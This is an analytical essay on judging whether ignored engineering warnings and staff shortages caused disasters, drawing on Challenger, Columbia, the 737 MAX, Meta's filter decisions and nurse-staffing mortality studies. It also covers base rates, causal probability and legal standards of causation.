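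George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly said that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until it was clear nobody was listening, and that Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason remembered a more technical discussion, which covered tests in which an O-ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching.

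Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it tried to prove they would fail, and it could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that this standard was unreasonable. Five of the seals held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The objection reached people who could stop the launch. Given Hardy's promise, Thiokol's managers needed only to stand by their first recommendation. But the objection did not reach the top launch officials. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it on. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument. Mulloy defended this by saying that the people responsible for the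 boosters had settled the matter and that no launch rule required him to report it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers' charts survive, and so do older documents about the same seals, including an August 1985 memo by Thompson that the Online Ethics Center reproduces. That night Thiokol faxed NASA its final position, in favour of launching. Someone who found only the fax would not learn that the company had recommended against launching a few hours earlier. For the half-hour off the line, the commission had to rely on what the participants remembered after the accident.

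### The requests for pictures of Columbia

A day after Columbia's launch in January 2003, NASA staff reviewing film of the ascent confirmed that debris had hit the shuttle. Bob Page, who led the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the left wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request such images from the military and agreed to look into it. This was the first of three requests, according to the investigation board's account in Spaceflight Now. All three came before the shuttle broke up on 1 February and concerned the damage that destroyed it. They were requests for information, though, not for managers to reverse a decision.

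It is harder to say whether the requests reached someone who could act. Hale could make enquiries, but The New York Times (2003) reported that Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. She had evidently heard something, because she said she tried to find out who wanted images at a meeting on 22 January. She said nobody spoke up. CBS News reports that Rocha, a structural engineer who did want them, later said he regretted his silence. He had already sent an e-mail four days into the flight, asking whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. Nobody answered it, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

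NASA withdrew one request, and a headquarters official turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help. If Ham's account is right, she did not overrule the engineers, because they had not told her they needed pictures. In defending herself this way, she also in effect admits that their requests got lost before reaching her. "Ignored" or "mishandled" is therefore safer than "overruled", at least for her part.

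The board could trace this because so much of it happened by e-mail. It counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. But Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

### Curtis Ewbank and the 737 MAX

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint in April 2019, seven weeks after the second 737 MAX crash. Gates, Miletich and Kamb (2019) reported in *Boeing whistleblower* that he accused managers of blocking safety improvements to save money. The complaint came too late to count as a warning, but it described a proposal that he and his colleagues had made around 2014.

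They wanted to add a system called synthetic airspeed. An aircraft normally measures its speed through the air with small tubes on the fuselage, which a bird strike can damage. Synthetic airspeed provides a separate check by calculating the speed from other readings, including the angle of attack, which is roughly the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the two results disagree, the aircraft's automatic systems stop using the data. Boeing already had a version on its 787.

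Both MAX crashes began with a false angle-of-attack reading, which made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Ewbank's group had not warned about MCAS. When they made their proposal, MCAS was milder and also needed a high G-force before it would act, and nobody had identified it as a danger. Boeing removed the G-force requirement in March 2016, nearly a year after Ewbank had left the company for a time. Ewbank argued that synthetic airspeed would still have detected the false reading, whichever system was using it.

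Two former colleagues agreed that the system might well have prevented the crashes, but Ewbank himself wrote that it was impossible to say for certain. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* suggested only that the system might have given the crew of the first aircraft another clue that a sensor had failed, and noted that the second crew had diagnosed the problem correctly without it. Gates and his co-authors also pointed out that Boeing could have got the same protection more simply by making MCAS compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

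According to the complaint, managers rejected the idea twice because of cost and its possible effect on pilot training, and then Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, rejected it for the same reasons. Training mattered a great deal to Boeing because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. One of Ewbank's colleagues said his manager had told him that Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

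There were also engineering doubts. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX who thought highly of Ewbank, remembered the system as less ready than its supporters believed. TravelPulse's *Engineer Claims Boeing Prioritized Cost Over Safety During 737 MAX Development* cites an unnamed former senior employee who said it was unclear whether the MAX had enough sensors for the system. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House committee that he had not known of the proposal. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not require the function.

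Documents from the time confirm part of Ewbank's account. A Boeing technical pilot warned in a February 2013 e-mail that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardise the training goal, and a Boeing document of March 2014 recommended synthetic airspeed for the 737. Neither document shows that Teal refused it. The committee's evidence for the refusal was newspaper reports of Ewbank's complaint, so the complaint, the newspapers and the committee's report count as one source on this point. Minutes of the meeting with Teal would be a second source.

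### Meta's refused proposals on teenagers' well-being

Massachusetts sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023 over Instagram's effects on young people. Its complaint, which became public with fewer redactions the next month, quotes internal messages about proposals that Mark Zuckerberg rejected or left unanswered.

One proposal was to ban camera filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. Several executives supported it, including Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design. Zuckerberg rejected it in April 2020, saying that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but did not think it was right given the risks. Her objection was specific, it reached the person with the final say, and there is a written record of it.

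A ban would have taken away something many users, including adults, wanted, and Zuckerberg was entitled to ask for evidence before imposing one. Meta has also said that filters exist on every major platform and that it bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery. But he put the burden of proof on the people who saw a danger, much as NASA's managers did with Thiokol, and a lack of data does not show that a product is safe. An investigator could check his claim to have seen no data against the research his staff had sent him by then.

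The other proposal was for more staff. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked Zuckerberg to invest more in well-being work, partly because he expected more criticism and regulation. According to Massachusetts, Zuckerberg did not answer for months. The request reached the right person, but without a reply, there is no reasoning to assess. Zuckerberg may have been indifferent, or he may have thought other teams had stronger claims on the same money.

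Timing is difficult to judge in both cases because the alleged harm, unlike a crash, has no single date. The hazard also matches only part of the alleged harm. A filter might affect how teenagers feel about their faces, but it could hardly explain lost sleep or compulsive use, which are also part of the case against Instagram. A complaint quotes the messages that one side's lawyers chose, so a fair reading needs the whole exchange.

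| Question | Challenger | Columbia | 737 MAX | Meta's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harm? | Yes, the night before | Yes, during the flight | The proposal yes, the complaint no | No single date to compare |
| Same hazard? | Yes | Yes | Bad sensor data, but not MCAS | For body image at most |
| Reached someone who could act? | Yes, but not the top officials | In part | Yes, by Ewbank's account | Yes |
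| Reason for refusing? | Inconclusive data and a backup seal | Ham said nobody had claimed the request | Cost and pilot training | Demand, and no data showing harm |
| Record from the time? | Charts and a fax | E-mails | Of the proposal, but not of Teal's refusal | Messages quoted in a lawsuit |

### Specific objections and general warnings

Another Boeing engineer came much closer than Ewbank to identifying the fault behind the MAX crashes. The House committee found an e-mail from December 2015, 15 months before the MAX was approved, in which the engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The engineer had identified the exact hazard, but the e-mail was a question and not yet an objection.

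Boeing told the committee that its engineers and pilots had considered that a faulty sensor might trigger MCAS repeatedly, and had decided that crews could handle it with well-understood techniques. In June 2016 an engineer assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty, but it did not do so on either of the aircraft that crashed. Investigators can therefore use the e-mails to examine specific assumptions about how pilots would react and what the software would do.

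A 2021 Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers contains an even closer match. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, said that a specialist at the agency had warned of uncontrolled fire from the lithium-ion battery on Boeing's 787 and proposed a steel box vented to the outside. Collins said that managers overruled the specialist, and that the FAA required such a box after battery fires grounded the 787. This is one man's account, but the hazard and remedy it describes are specific enough for anyone with the files to check.

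The same Senate report contains much broader warnings. In a late 2019 FAA survey, 49 per cent of the employees who responded believed that safety concerns or incidents would not be addressed. Ewbank, who left in 2015, recalled his manager telling him that "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Such evidence may show that an organisation was likely to make mistakes, and it can justify an inspection or a change of management. But it would fit almost any accident that followed, so it can't show that managers knew about the particular fault.

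### Warnings that nothing followed

After an accident, investigators and reporters search old files for warnings. They have little reason to search after a flight lands safely, so most warnings that came to nothing stay unread, and the warnings people hear about are a biased sample.

Even the accident records contain signs of these other warnings. Hardy told the presidential commission that the Thiokol discussion was similar to those on many earlier flight-readiness issues. Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row before Challenger's last, and all six returned. When Ewbank's complaint became public, Todd Curtis, a former Boeing engineer, told FOX 13 Seattle that compromises of this kind are common and not necessarily wrong.

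Investigating only accidents can make the warnings before them look more reliable than they were. Suppose engineers at a company give 100 written warnings over several years. Managers overrule all of them, and five are followed by the accident the engineers described. Investigators who study only those five accidents find a warning before each one, so the managers seem to have ignored warnings that were always right. But no accident followed the other 95. For a manager who couldn't tell the warnings apart, the chance of an accident after any one of them was 5 per cent.

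To tell whether the warnings were any use, we need to compare that figure with the accident rate for decisions that nobody warned about. Suppose there were 900 of them. If 45 ended in accidents, the rate was also 5 per cent, and the warnings did not help managers predict accidents. If only one did, a decision with a warning was 45 times as likely to end in an accident, and the managers were ignoring very good information. The files on the five accidents could look the same in either case.

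Real warnings differ in strength, so the best count includes only those that resemble the one in question. For Challenger, that would mean finding out how often a contractor's head of engineering had formally recommended against a launch, and what happened afterwards. If such recommendations were very rare, Hardy's comparison with earlier discussions is much weaker.

Managers who had no good reason to expect an accident may still have been wrong to take the risk. If acting on a warning always prevents the accident, the company in the example would have to act on 100 warnings to prevent five accidents, or 20 for each. That is worth doing whenever an accident would be more than 20 times as bad as acting on a warning. Postponing a shuttle launch clearly meets this standard, and NASA had already postponed Challenger's by a day because of crosswinds. It is less clear whether a company should install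 a new system on thousands of aircraft, particularly if the system is one of many proposed improvements and nobody is sure it will work.

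## Testing a claim that a shortage caused a harm

Even when records confirm a shortage, several other things must be true before we can blame it for an accident. They are easier to judge one at a time.

### The links between a shortage and a harm

Suppose a factory had too few inspectors, and one of its aircraft later lost a part in flight. A whistleblower who says "we didn't have enough inspectors, and this is the result" is making at least five claims. The table gives each claim an invented probability and lists evidence that could improve on that guess.

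| Link | Chance | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The shortage was real | 0.95 | Staff lists and records of workload |
| The missing inspectors would have done the relevant check | 0.6 | Inspection plans, and what inspectors skipped when they were busy |
| The check would have found the fault | 0.5 | How often the same check catches known faults |
| Managers would have acted on the finding | 0.5 | What they did about earlier findings of the same kind |
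| Acting would have prevented the harm | 1 | Engineering tests |

Multiplying the figures gives about 0.14, or a one in seven chance that the shortage caused the accident. The claim is therefore probably false, even though none of its steps is far-fetched. For the probability to reach one half, the four uncertain steps would have to average about 84 per cent each.

Each figure is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it hold. The figure for managers is the chance that they would act on a fault that an inspector had found and written up. Their record with vague complaints might be much worse, and using it here would make the total too low.

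The calculation also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Proving the shortage beyond doubt raises the total only from 14 to 15 per cent. Finding that managers had fixed nine out of ten similar faults raises it to 26 per cent. More documents about headcount may therefore add very little support to a whistleblower's claim that the shortage caused the harm.

A shortage can also lead to the same harm by several routes, which raises the total chance that it caused the harm. Mechanics who know that an inspector will look at their work may take more care, so a full staff might have prevented the fault from arising. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this if the shortage was real. The inspection route has a 15 per cent chance on the same assumption. If the two routes are independent, the chance that a full staff would have prevented the harm by at least one of them is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80),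 or 32 per cent. Allowing for the small doubt about whether the shortage was real lowers this to 30 per cent. If both routes depend on the same managers, they are not independent, and the total will usually be lower.

A claim that managers overruled an objection depends on fewer uncertain steps, because someone has already found the hazard and reported it. It is still uncertain whether acting on the report would have helped, and for Columbia nobody could answer that question.

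### Five tests

Good figures for every step from shortage to harm are rare, so investigators also look for patterns they would expect to see if the shortage caused the harm. It makes sense to start with timing, because checking it may take an afternoon, while comparing many workplaces can take years.

A shortage can have caused a harm only if it existed when the faulty work was done, which may be long before the harm. Boeing's plan to cut 450 inspectors in 2019 cannot explain a fault in either 737 MAX that crashed, because Boeing had delivered both by the end of 2018. The shortage of skilled workers that Ed Pierson described came earlier, so its timing does not rule it out as a cause.

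If the timing fits, the next test is whether someone can explain what the missing staff would have done and how that would have interrupted the events. Snopes's suggestion that understaffing delayed Facebook's reply lacks such an explanation, because the inquiry may never have reached the understaffed team.

The next step is to consider rival causes. The hardest to deal with are those that produce both the shortage and the harm. When a factory raises production, each inspector has more to check, and rushed mechanics may make more mistakes. More faults will then reach customers even if the inspectors catch the same proportion as before. Someone who looked only at the inspectors' workload would blame the shortage for all the extra faults.

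The fourth test is to estimate what would have happened without the shortage by comparing the unit with others that had enough staff but were otherwise similar. According to John Barnett, Boeing's plants in Charleston and around Seattle had very different ratios of mechanics to inspectors. But they also had different workforces and mostly built different aircraft, so a difference in defects could have several explanations. It may be fairer to compare a factory with itself in a better-staffed year.

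Finally, if a shortage causes harm, a worse shortage should usually cause more. Harm that rises steadily with the shortage is good evidence that the shortage caused it, although other causes can increase at the same time. A shortage may still have caused harm without this pattern, because some kinds of safety work fail all at once. A control room might run equally well with three operators or two, and fail completely with none.

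NASA lost two shuttles, which is far too few for the last two tests. Investigators can sometimes use minor faults instead, such as damage that engineers find after a landing. But they have to be careful about who counts the faults. Fewer inspectors will probably record fewer faults, so a shortage can make an organisation look safer in its records.

### Nurse staffing and deaths in hospital

Hospitals are a much better place to apply these tests. Thousands of wards do similar work with different numbers of nurses, and enough patients die for researchers to detect differences of a few per cent in death rates.

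*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2014) compared 300 hospitals. The researchers asked 26,516 nurses how many patients and nurses were on their ward during their last shift, and used the answers to calculate each hospital's average number of patients per nurse. These averages ranged from 3.4 to 17.9. The researchers also obtained records for 422,730 patients aged 50 or over who had undergone common operations. Of these, 5,381 (about 1.3 per cent) died in hospital within 30 days of admission.

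Each additional patient per nurse was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.068, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.031 to 1.106). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When deaths are this rare, 7 per cent higher odds mean almost exactly 7 per cent higher risk. That is about nine deaths per 10,000 such patients on top of the usual 127.

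This result depends heavily on how the researchers allowed for other possible causes. When they allowed only for differences between countries, the odds ratio was 1.005, which is practically no association. The 7 per cent appeared once they also allowed for the patients' age, illnesses and type of operation, the hospital's size and equipment, and the nurses' education and working environment. One possible reason is that well-staffed hospitals treat sicker patients, which would hide the benefit of having more nurses. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on how accurately the hospitals recorded how sick their patients were.

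A hospital that is short of nurses may also be short of doctors. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* (Griffiths, Ball and colleagues, 2016) therefore took account of doctors and support workers when examining nurse staffing and deaths in 137 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals.

The European study is weakest on timing. Its patient records date from 2007 to 2009, but the nurses answered the survey in 2009 and 2010, so many of the deaths came before the researchers measured staffing. This matters little if a hospital's staffing changes slowly. But a study of one period also can't show whether deaths fall when a hospital hires more nurses, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that such data provide little evidence about cause. Almost all of the 35 studies in a 2014 review also used data from a single period, according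 to *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of the research.

A change in the law in Queensland, Australia, allowed a better test. From 1 July 2016, the state required 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients on day and evening shifts in certain wards, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that the rule did not cover, using records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it.

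The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11 per cent in the hospitals with the new ratios (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.84 to 0.95). In the comparison hospitals they rose by 7 per cent, which could have been chance (1.07, interval 0.97 to 1.17). The test is a direct comparison of the two changes, because a clear change in one group and an unclear one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives about 0.83, with an interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.93 if the two estimates are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

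McHugh and colleagues also examined how much staffing changed in each hospital. A reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of death, close to the European estimate, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.86 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect. They could measure staffing reliably in 36 of the 55 hospitals. Among those 36, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21.

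Nurses' answers to the surveys give some evidence of how a shortage could cause harm. Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021), in *RN4CAST Australia*, a presentation of the Queensland results, reported that before the change nearly one nurse in three said there were too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. Later, each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 13 per cent lower odds of a nurse reporting too little time to notice such changes. In Europe, Sermeus (2016), in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, reported that one nurse in four had no time to watch patients properly. These answers are relevant to whether missing staff would have done the relevant check, but they are nurses' accounts of their own work, and only 32 per cent of those invited answered the first Queensland survey and 27 per cent the second.

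Another weakness of the Queensland design is that the government did not choose at random which hospitals to cover. If those hospitals were improving faster for some other reason, the comparison would make the improvement look like an effect of the nurses.

Newer research compares each ward with itself over time, which controls for many of the permanent differences between hospitals. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, linked daily staff rosters to 626,313 admissions in 185 English hospital units. They counted a day as understaffed if nursing hours per patient were below that ward's average. Each understaffed day during a patient's first five days in hospital was associated with an 8 per cent higher hazard of death (roughly, the risk of dying at any given moment) during the month after admission.

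This fits the idea that more shortage does more harm. However, the calculation assumes that each extra day raises the hazard by the same proportion, so it can't show whether a fifth bad day is as dangerous as the first. Also, if several very sick people arrive at once, nursing hours per patient fall and deaths may rise for reasons that have little to do with staffing. The researchers adjusted for each patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all.

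In one of the results, a shortage of nursing support staff was associated with fewer deaths among the most acutely ill patients. The shortage itself is unlikely to have saved anyone, so some other difference between short-staffed days and other days may have influenced the figures.

Even so, studies with different weaknesses give similar estimates for registered nurses, and the Queensland hospitals improved after their staffing improved. It is reasonable to conclude that nurse shortages cause some deaths.

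The 7 per cent should not be applied to other safety staff, or even to every hospital. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe most causes as components that do harm only in combination with others, so the strength of one depends on how common the others are. For example, a missing nurse matters most when patients are likely to deteriorate without warning, and a missing aircraft inspector when mechanics are making many mistakes.

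### From an average to a single case

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person or event. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses general causation. A bereaved family needs to know whether the shortage caused a particular death, which is a question of specific causation.

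Suppose a patient dies in a hospital where each nurse has one patient more than in similar hospitals. If the risk of death is 7 per cent higher there, the hospital will have 107 deaths for every 100 it would otherwise have had. The seven extra deaths are 0.07/1.07 of the total, or about 6.5 per cent. This excess share is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, or the risk with the shortage divided by the risk without it.

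| Relative risk | Excess share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 6.5% | One more patient per nurse |
| 1.5 | 33% | Invented |
| 2 | 50% | The point at which extra cases equal the rest |
| 2.4 | 59% | Severe nurse shortages in one Spanish study |
| 20 | 95% | An illustrative figure for smoking and lung cancer |

Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The excess share exceeds 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2, and one extra patient per nurse multiplies the risk by only 1.068. If each further patient multiplied it by the same amount, doubling the risk would take between ten and eleven extra patients per nurse. Only hospitals at the extremes of the European study differed by that much.

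A more serious shortage might push the excess share above half. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, which had on average about two-thirds of the nursing hours their patients needed. Patients who got at least nine-tenths of the hours they needed had 0.41 times the other patients' risk of death, which means the other patients' risk was about 2.4 times as high. But the study looked at a single period, and the formula works only if the shortage caused the whole difference. If sicker patients also had worse nursing coverage, the true excess share could be well under half.

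Even a correct excess share is not strictly the probability that the shortage caused a particular death. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why with an invented group of people exposed to radiation from a weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia. Only 18 would have done so without the radiation, so the excess is six cases, or 25 per cent of the 24.

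This could have happened in two ways. The radiation might have given leukaemia to six people and had no effect on the other 18, in which case the chance that it caused any one case is 25 per cent. Or it might have made everyone who was going to get leukaemia get it five years early. Then 18 of the 24 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but the radiation contributed to every case, so the chance is 100 per cent. Because the number of cases is the same either way, more data of this kind would not show which happened. That takes knowledge of how radiation causes the disease.

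The same could be true of nursing. Suppose a shortage leads a nurse to miss a warning sign, and a patient dies on the tenth day after admission instead of the twentieth. Both dates fall within 30 days of admission, so the death doesn't add to the excess deaths. But the patient still lost ten days of life, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that legal definitions of cause often include making a harm happen sooner.

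The excess share is therefore better treated as a minimum. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, makes this argument against a decision of South Korea's Supreme Court, which had held that a population-level link between smoking and lung cancer did not establish the cause of one smoker's disease. If smokers are 20 times as likely to get lung cancer, the chance that smoking caused a typical smoker's case is at least 95 per cent. A relative risk below 2 does not show that the chance is below half, because the formula gives only a lower limit. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that experts so often treated the excess share as equal to the chance of causation that the mistake had entered court precedents and legislation.

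A related mistake is to divide responsibility for an accident among its causes as if the shares had to add up to 100%. Some people with lung cancer would not have developed it without both smoking and asbestos exposure. Each of these cases counts fully towards both smoking's share and asbestos's share, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%, as Greenland and Robins note. Similarly, an aircraft accident might have needed both a bad design and too few inspectors, so proving that the design was to blame would not rule out understaffing as another cause.

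Evidence about the individual case can change the answer entirely. Suppose a patient's chart shows that nurses should have checked her every hour, that nobody did so for six hours because one nurse was covering two wards, and that her blood pressure was falling throughout. Her family could use the records to argue each step from the short staffing to her death, and the 7 per cent average would hardly matter. Nor would the average matter if she died of something that no nurse could have noticed or treated.

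Statistics can give stronger evidence of cause when the harm is normally rare. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* describes one dental surgeon's practice, where 14 of 3,756 patients developed an infection of the heart's lining. It compares that risk, about 0.37 per cent, with the risk from other possible causes, such as age and damaged heart valves. In the general population the disease affects a few people in every 100,000 each year, so 14 cases are very hard to explain unless the practice was a cause. Many deaths after surgery have other causes, so the effect of a nurse shortage is rarely as clear.

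### What different decisions require

Courts, accident investigators and regulators ask different questions about cause, so a claim may fail in one setting and succeed in another on the same evidence.

| Standard | Where it applies | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Most civil claims for injury | The harm would probably not have happened, or not so soon, without the shortage |
| Substantial factor | Some American injury cases, including the 2026 Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube | The conduct contributed more than trivially, though other causes may have contributed too |
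| Contributing factor | Accident investigations | The shortage made the harm more likely or worse |
| Probable cause | Reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board | The board's formal judgement of why the accident happened, without deciding legal liability |
| Deception | Many consumer-protection cases brought by governments | A misleading statement to the public, without proof that it injured anyone |

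The but-for test can give an odd result when an organisation has two failings. For example, a team may have been too small to find a fault that its managers would have ignored anyway. More staff alone would not have prevented the accident, and neither would better managers alone, because they would have had no report to act on. Neither failing is a but-for cause by itself, although fixing both would have prevented the accident. The company could therefore truthfully say of each failing that fixing it alone would have changed nothing.

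Accident investigators avoid this problem because their purpose is to prevent the next accident, and they can recommend fixing both. The safety board's statement of probable cause can name a management failure without estimating its share of the blame. After a panel came off a 737 in January 2024, for instance, the board cited inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. Such a finding is strong evidence about what went wrong, but a court would not necessarily hold the company liable. American law also bars the parties to a damages suit from using the board's report as evidence.

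The substantial-factor test is sometimes only slightly more flexible than the but-for test. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed to the harm and its role was more than remote or trivial. In many cases the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the but-for test.

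The government may not have to prove any injury in a deception case. The state case against Meta that a New Mexico jury decided in 2026 was partly a deception case. If a company tells the public that its safety team has everything it needs while its own documents describe a crippling shortage, the resource claim and the public statement may be most of what a regulator needs. A private person who wants compensation usually still has to show a loss.

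In the factory example, a claim for damages that relied only on the 14 per cent estimate would fail. Investigators could still treat the shortage as a contributing factor if they were satisfied that it had made the accident more likely. A deception case would not depend on the estimate.

### Acting before anyone has proved the cause

A decision to hire more inspectors can be justified by weaker evidence of causation than a decision to assign blame. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote in the 1980s that a government agency may regulate a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship". A court deciding an injury claim needs a probability above 50 per cent. The difference is sensible because a regulator, like a manager who receives a warning, can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm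 it might prevent.

Deciding whether to hire more inspectors also requires an estimate of how likely an accident is, which the chain of links does not supply. Suppose the factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion, and a full staff of inspectors would prevent 14 per cent of such accidents. Hiring them would save an average of $14 million a year. If they cost $10 million a year, the company should hire them, even though the shortage would probably not be the cause of any one accident. If the yearly chance of an accident were 0.1 per cent, the saving would be only $1.4 million, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

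The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is very large or permanent and the remedy is cheap and easy to reverse. It also needs a plausible mechanism, since otherwise almost any department could demand more staff by describing a disaster. Besides the cost of salaries, hiring may harm patients elsewhere if experienced nurses are scarce, because one hospital may fill its vacancies by taking nurses from another.

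Small effects can justify large spending when they apply to many people. Among a million surgical patients like those in the European study, one extra patient per nurse would be associated with roughly 870 more deaths, although hardly any family could use that figure to prove that their relative's death was one of them. Saville and colleagues estimated that ending nurse understaffing in the English units would cost £2,778 in staff pay for each additional year of healthy life, well below the £10,000 threshold they used for good value. Their estimate assumes that the link between staffing and deaths is causal, but even if extra staff brought only half the estimated benefit, the cost would double to about £5,600 and still be under the threshold.

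A precaution can also produce the missing evidence, if someone measures the outcome before and after, as researchers did in Queensland.

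## Shuttle losses and Boeing defects: what investigators did and did not blame on resources

Critics inside NASA and Boeing linked shortages to the loss of two shuttles and to the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX, which seemed to support their claims. Official investigators of the five accidents often agreed that NASA or Boeing had been short of something, but not always of what the critics had named, and they seldom concluded that more of it would have prevented the accident.

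| Accident | Physical cause | Organisational cause | Findings on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Hot gas leaked through a booster joint | A flawed decision to launch | Staff cuts had weakened safety work, and a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident |
| Columbia, 2003 | Foam from the fuel tank broke the wing's heat protection | NASA's history and culture, including weak independent checks | Years of tight resources were among the roots, but the effect of the budget on safety had "no straightforward answer" |
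| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | A false sensor reading set off the MCAS software | A design that relied on one sensor, among other failings | None on staffing, and a dispute over whether a production fault caused the second false reading |
| 737 MAX door plug, 2024 | Four bolts were missing | Inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing | Boeing had managed a fall in its workers' experience badly |

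### Challenger

Hot gas got past the O-rings in a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch the contributing cause. It blamed that decision mainly on poor communication, because neither the engineers' objection nor the O-rings' recent history had reached the top officials.

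The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident dealt with staffing in a separate chapter on NASA's safety programme. It found that cuts at Marshall and headquarters had "seriously limited capability", and that the shrinking of Marshall's safety staff while flights increased had "adversely affected mission safety". It was more cautious about the accident itself, which it thought "might have been avoided" if the programme had functioned properly. The commission's idea of a properly functioning programme included independence and better reporting as well as enough staff, so its conclusion doesn't show what more staff alone would have achieved.

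Looking for trends was one task that the commission said the safety staff should have done. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one O-ring problem in the field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had one. Nobody analysed this change. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, said that if his staff had assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you".

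Bunn's remark supports the idea that an analyst would have found the trend. It also suggests the job was small, since his office already had the data and there had been only two dozen flights. An overworked office may well put off such work because it has no deadline. But the commission did not show that anyone at Marshall had wanted to do the analysis and lacked the time.

Several other failures described in the same chapter had little to do with staff numbers. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report most flight-safety problems to the shuttle programme office at Johnson, a change submitted by Johnson's own director of safety. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly problem reports to a long list of people, but only one of them, a flight control engineer, worked at Johnson. Much of the paperwork described the field joint as having a backup seal, although NASA had officially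 stopped relying on the backup in 1982. The error was still in the system five weeks after the accident.

NASA also had the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. The panel had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971, but the commission found no sign that it had ever studied the details of the booster joint. Extra safety engineers at Marshall might have done better because they would have been closer to the hardware, but they would still have worked under the director responsible for developing it.

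The evidence that NASA was short of time is stronger. The previous shuttle flight landed ten days before Challenger took off, and it too had O-ring erosion, meaning that hot gas had eaten into the rubber. Engineers had found the damage, but nobody had entered it in the problem-tracking system before Challenger launched. The commission concluded that NASA was either flying too often or needed a stronger safety programme. However, managers had accepted erosion on many earlier flights, so knowing about one more example might not have stopped them from launching.

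Roger Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 complained of a shortage of engineers to fix the seals, not of safety staff. A team that started that month would have had six months before the accident, which was probably too little time. After the accident, with the whole programme grounded, NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster, get it approved and fly again. But the team might have produced better test results on cold O-rings, which Boisjoly lacked when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern.

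### Diane Vaughan's explanation

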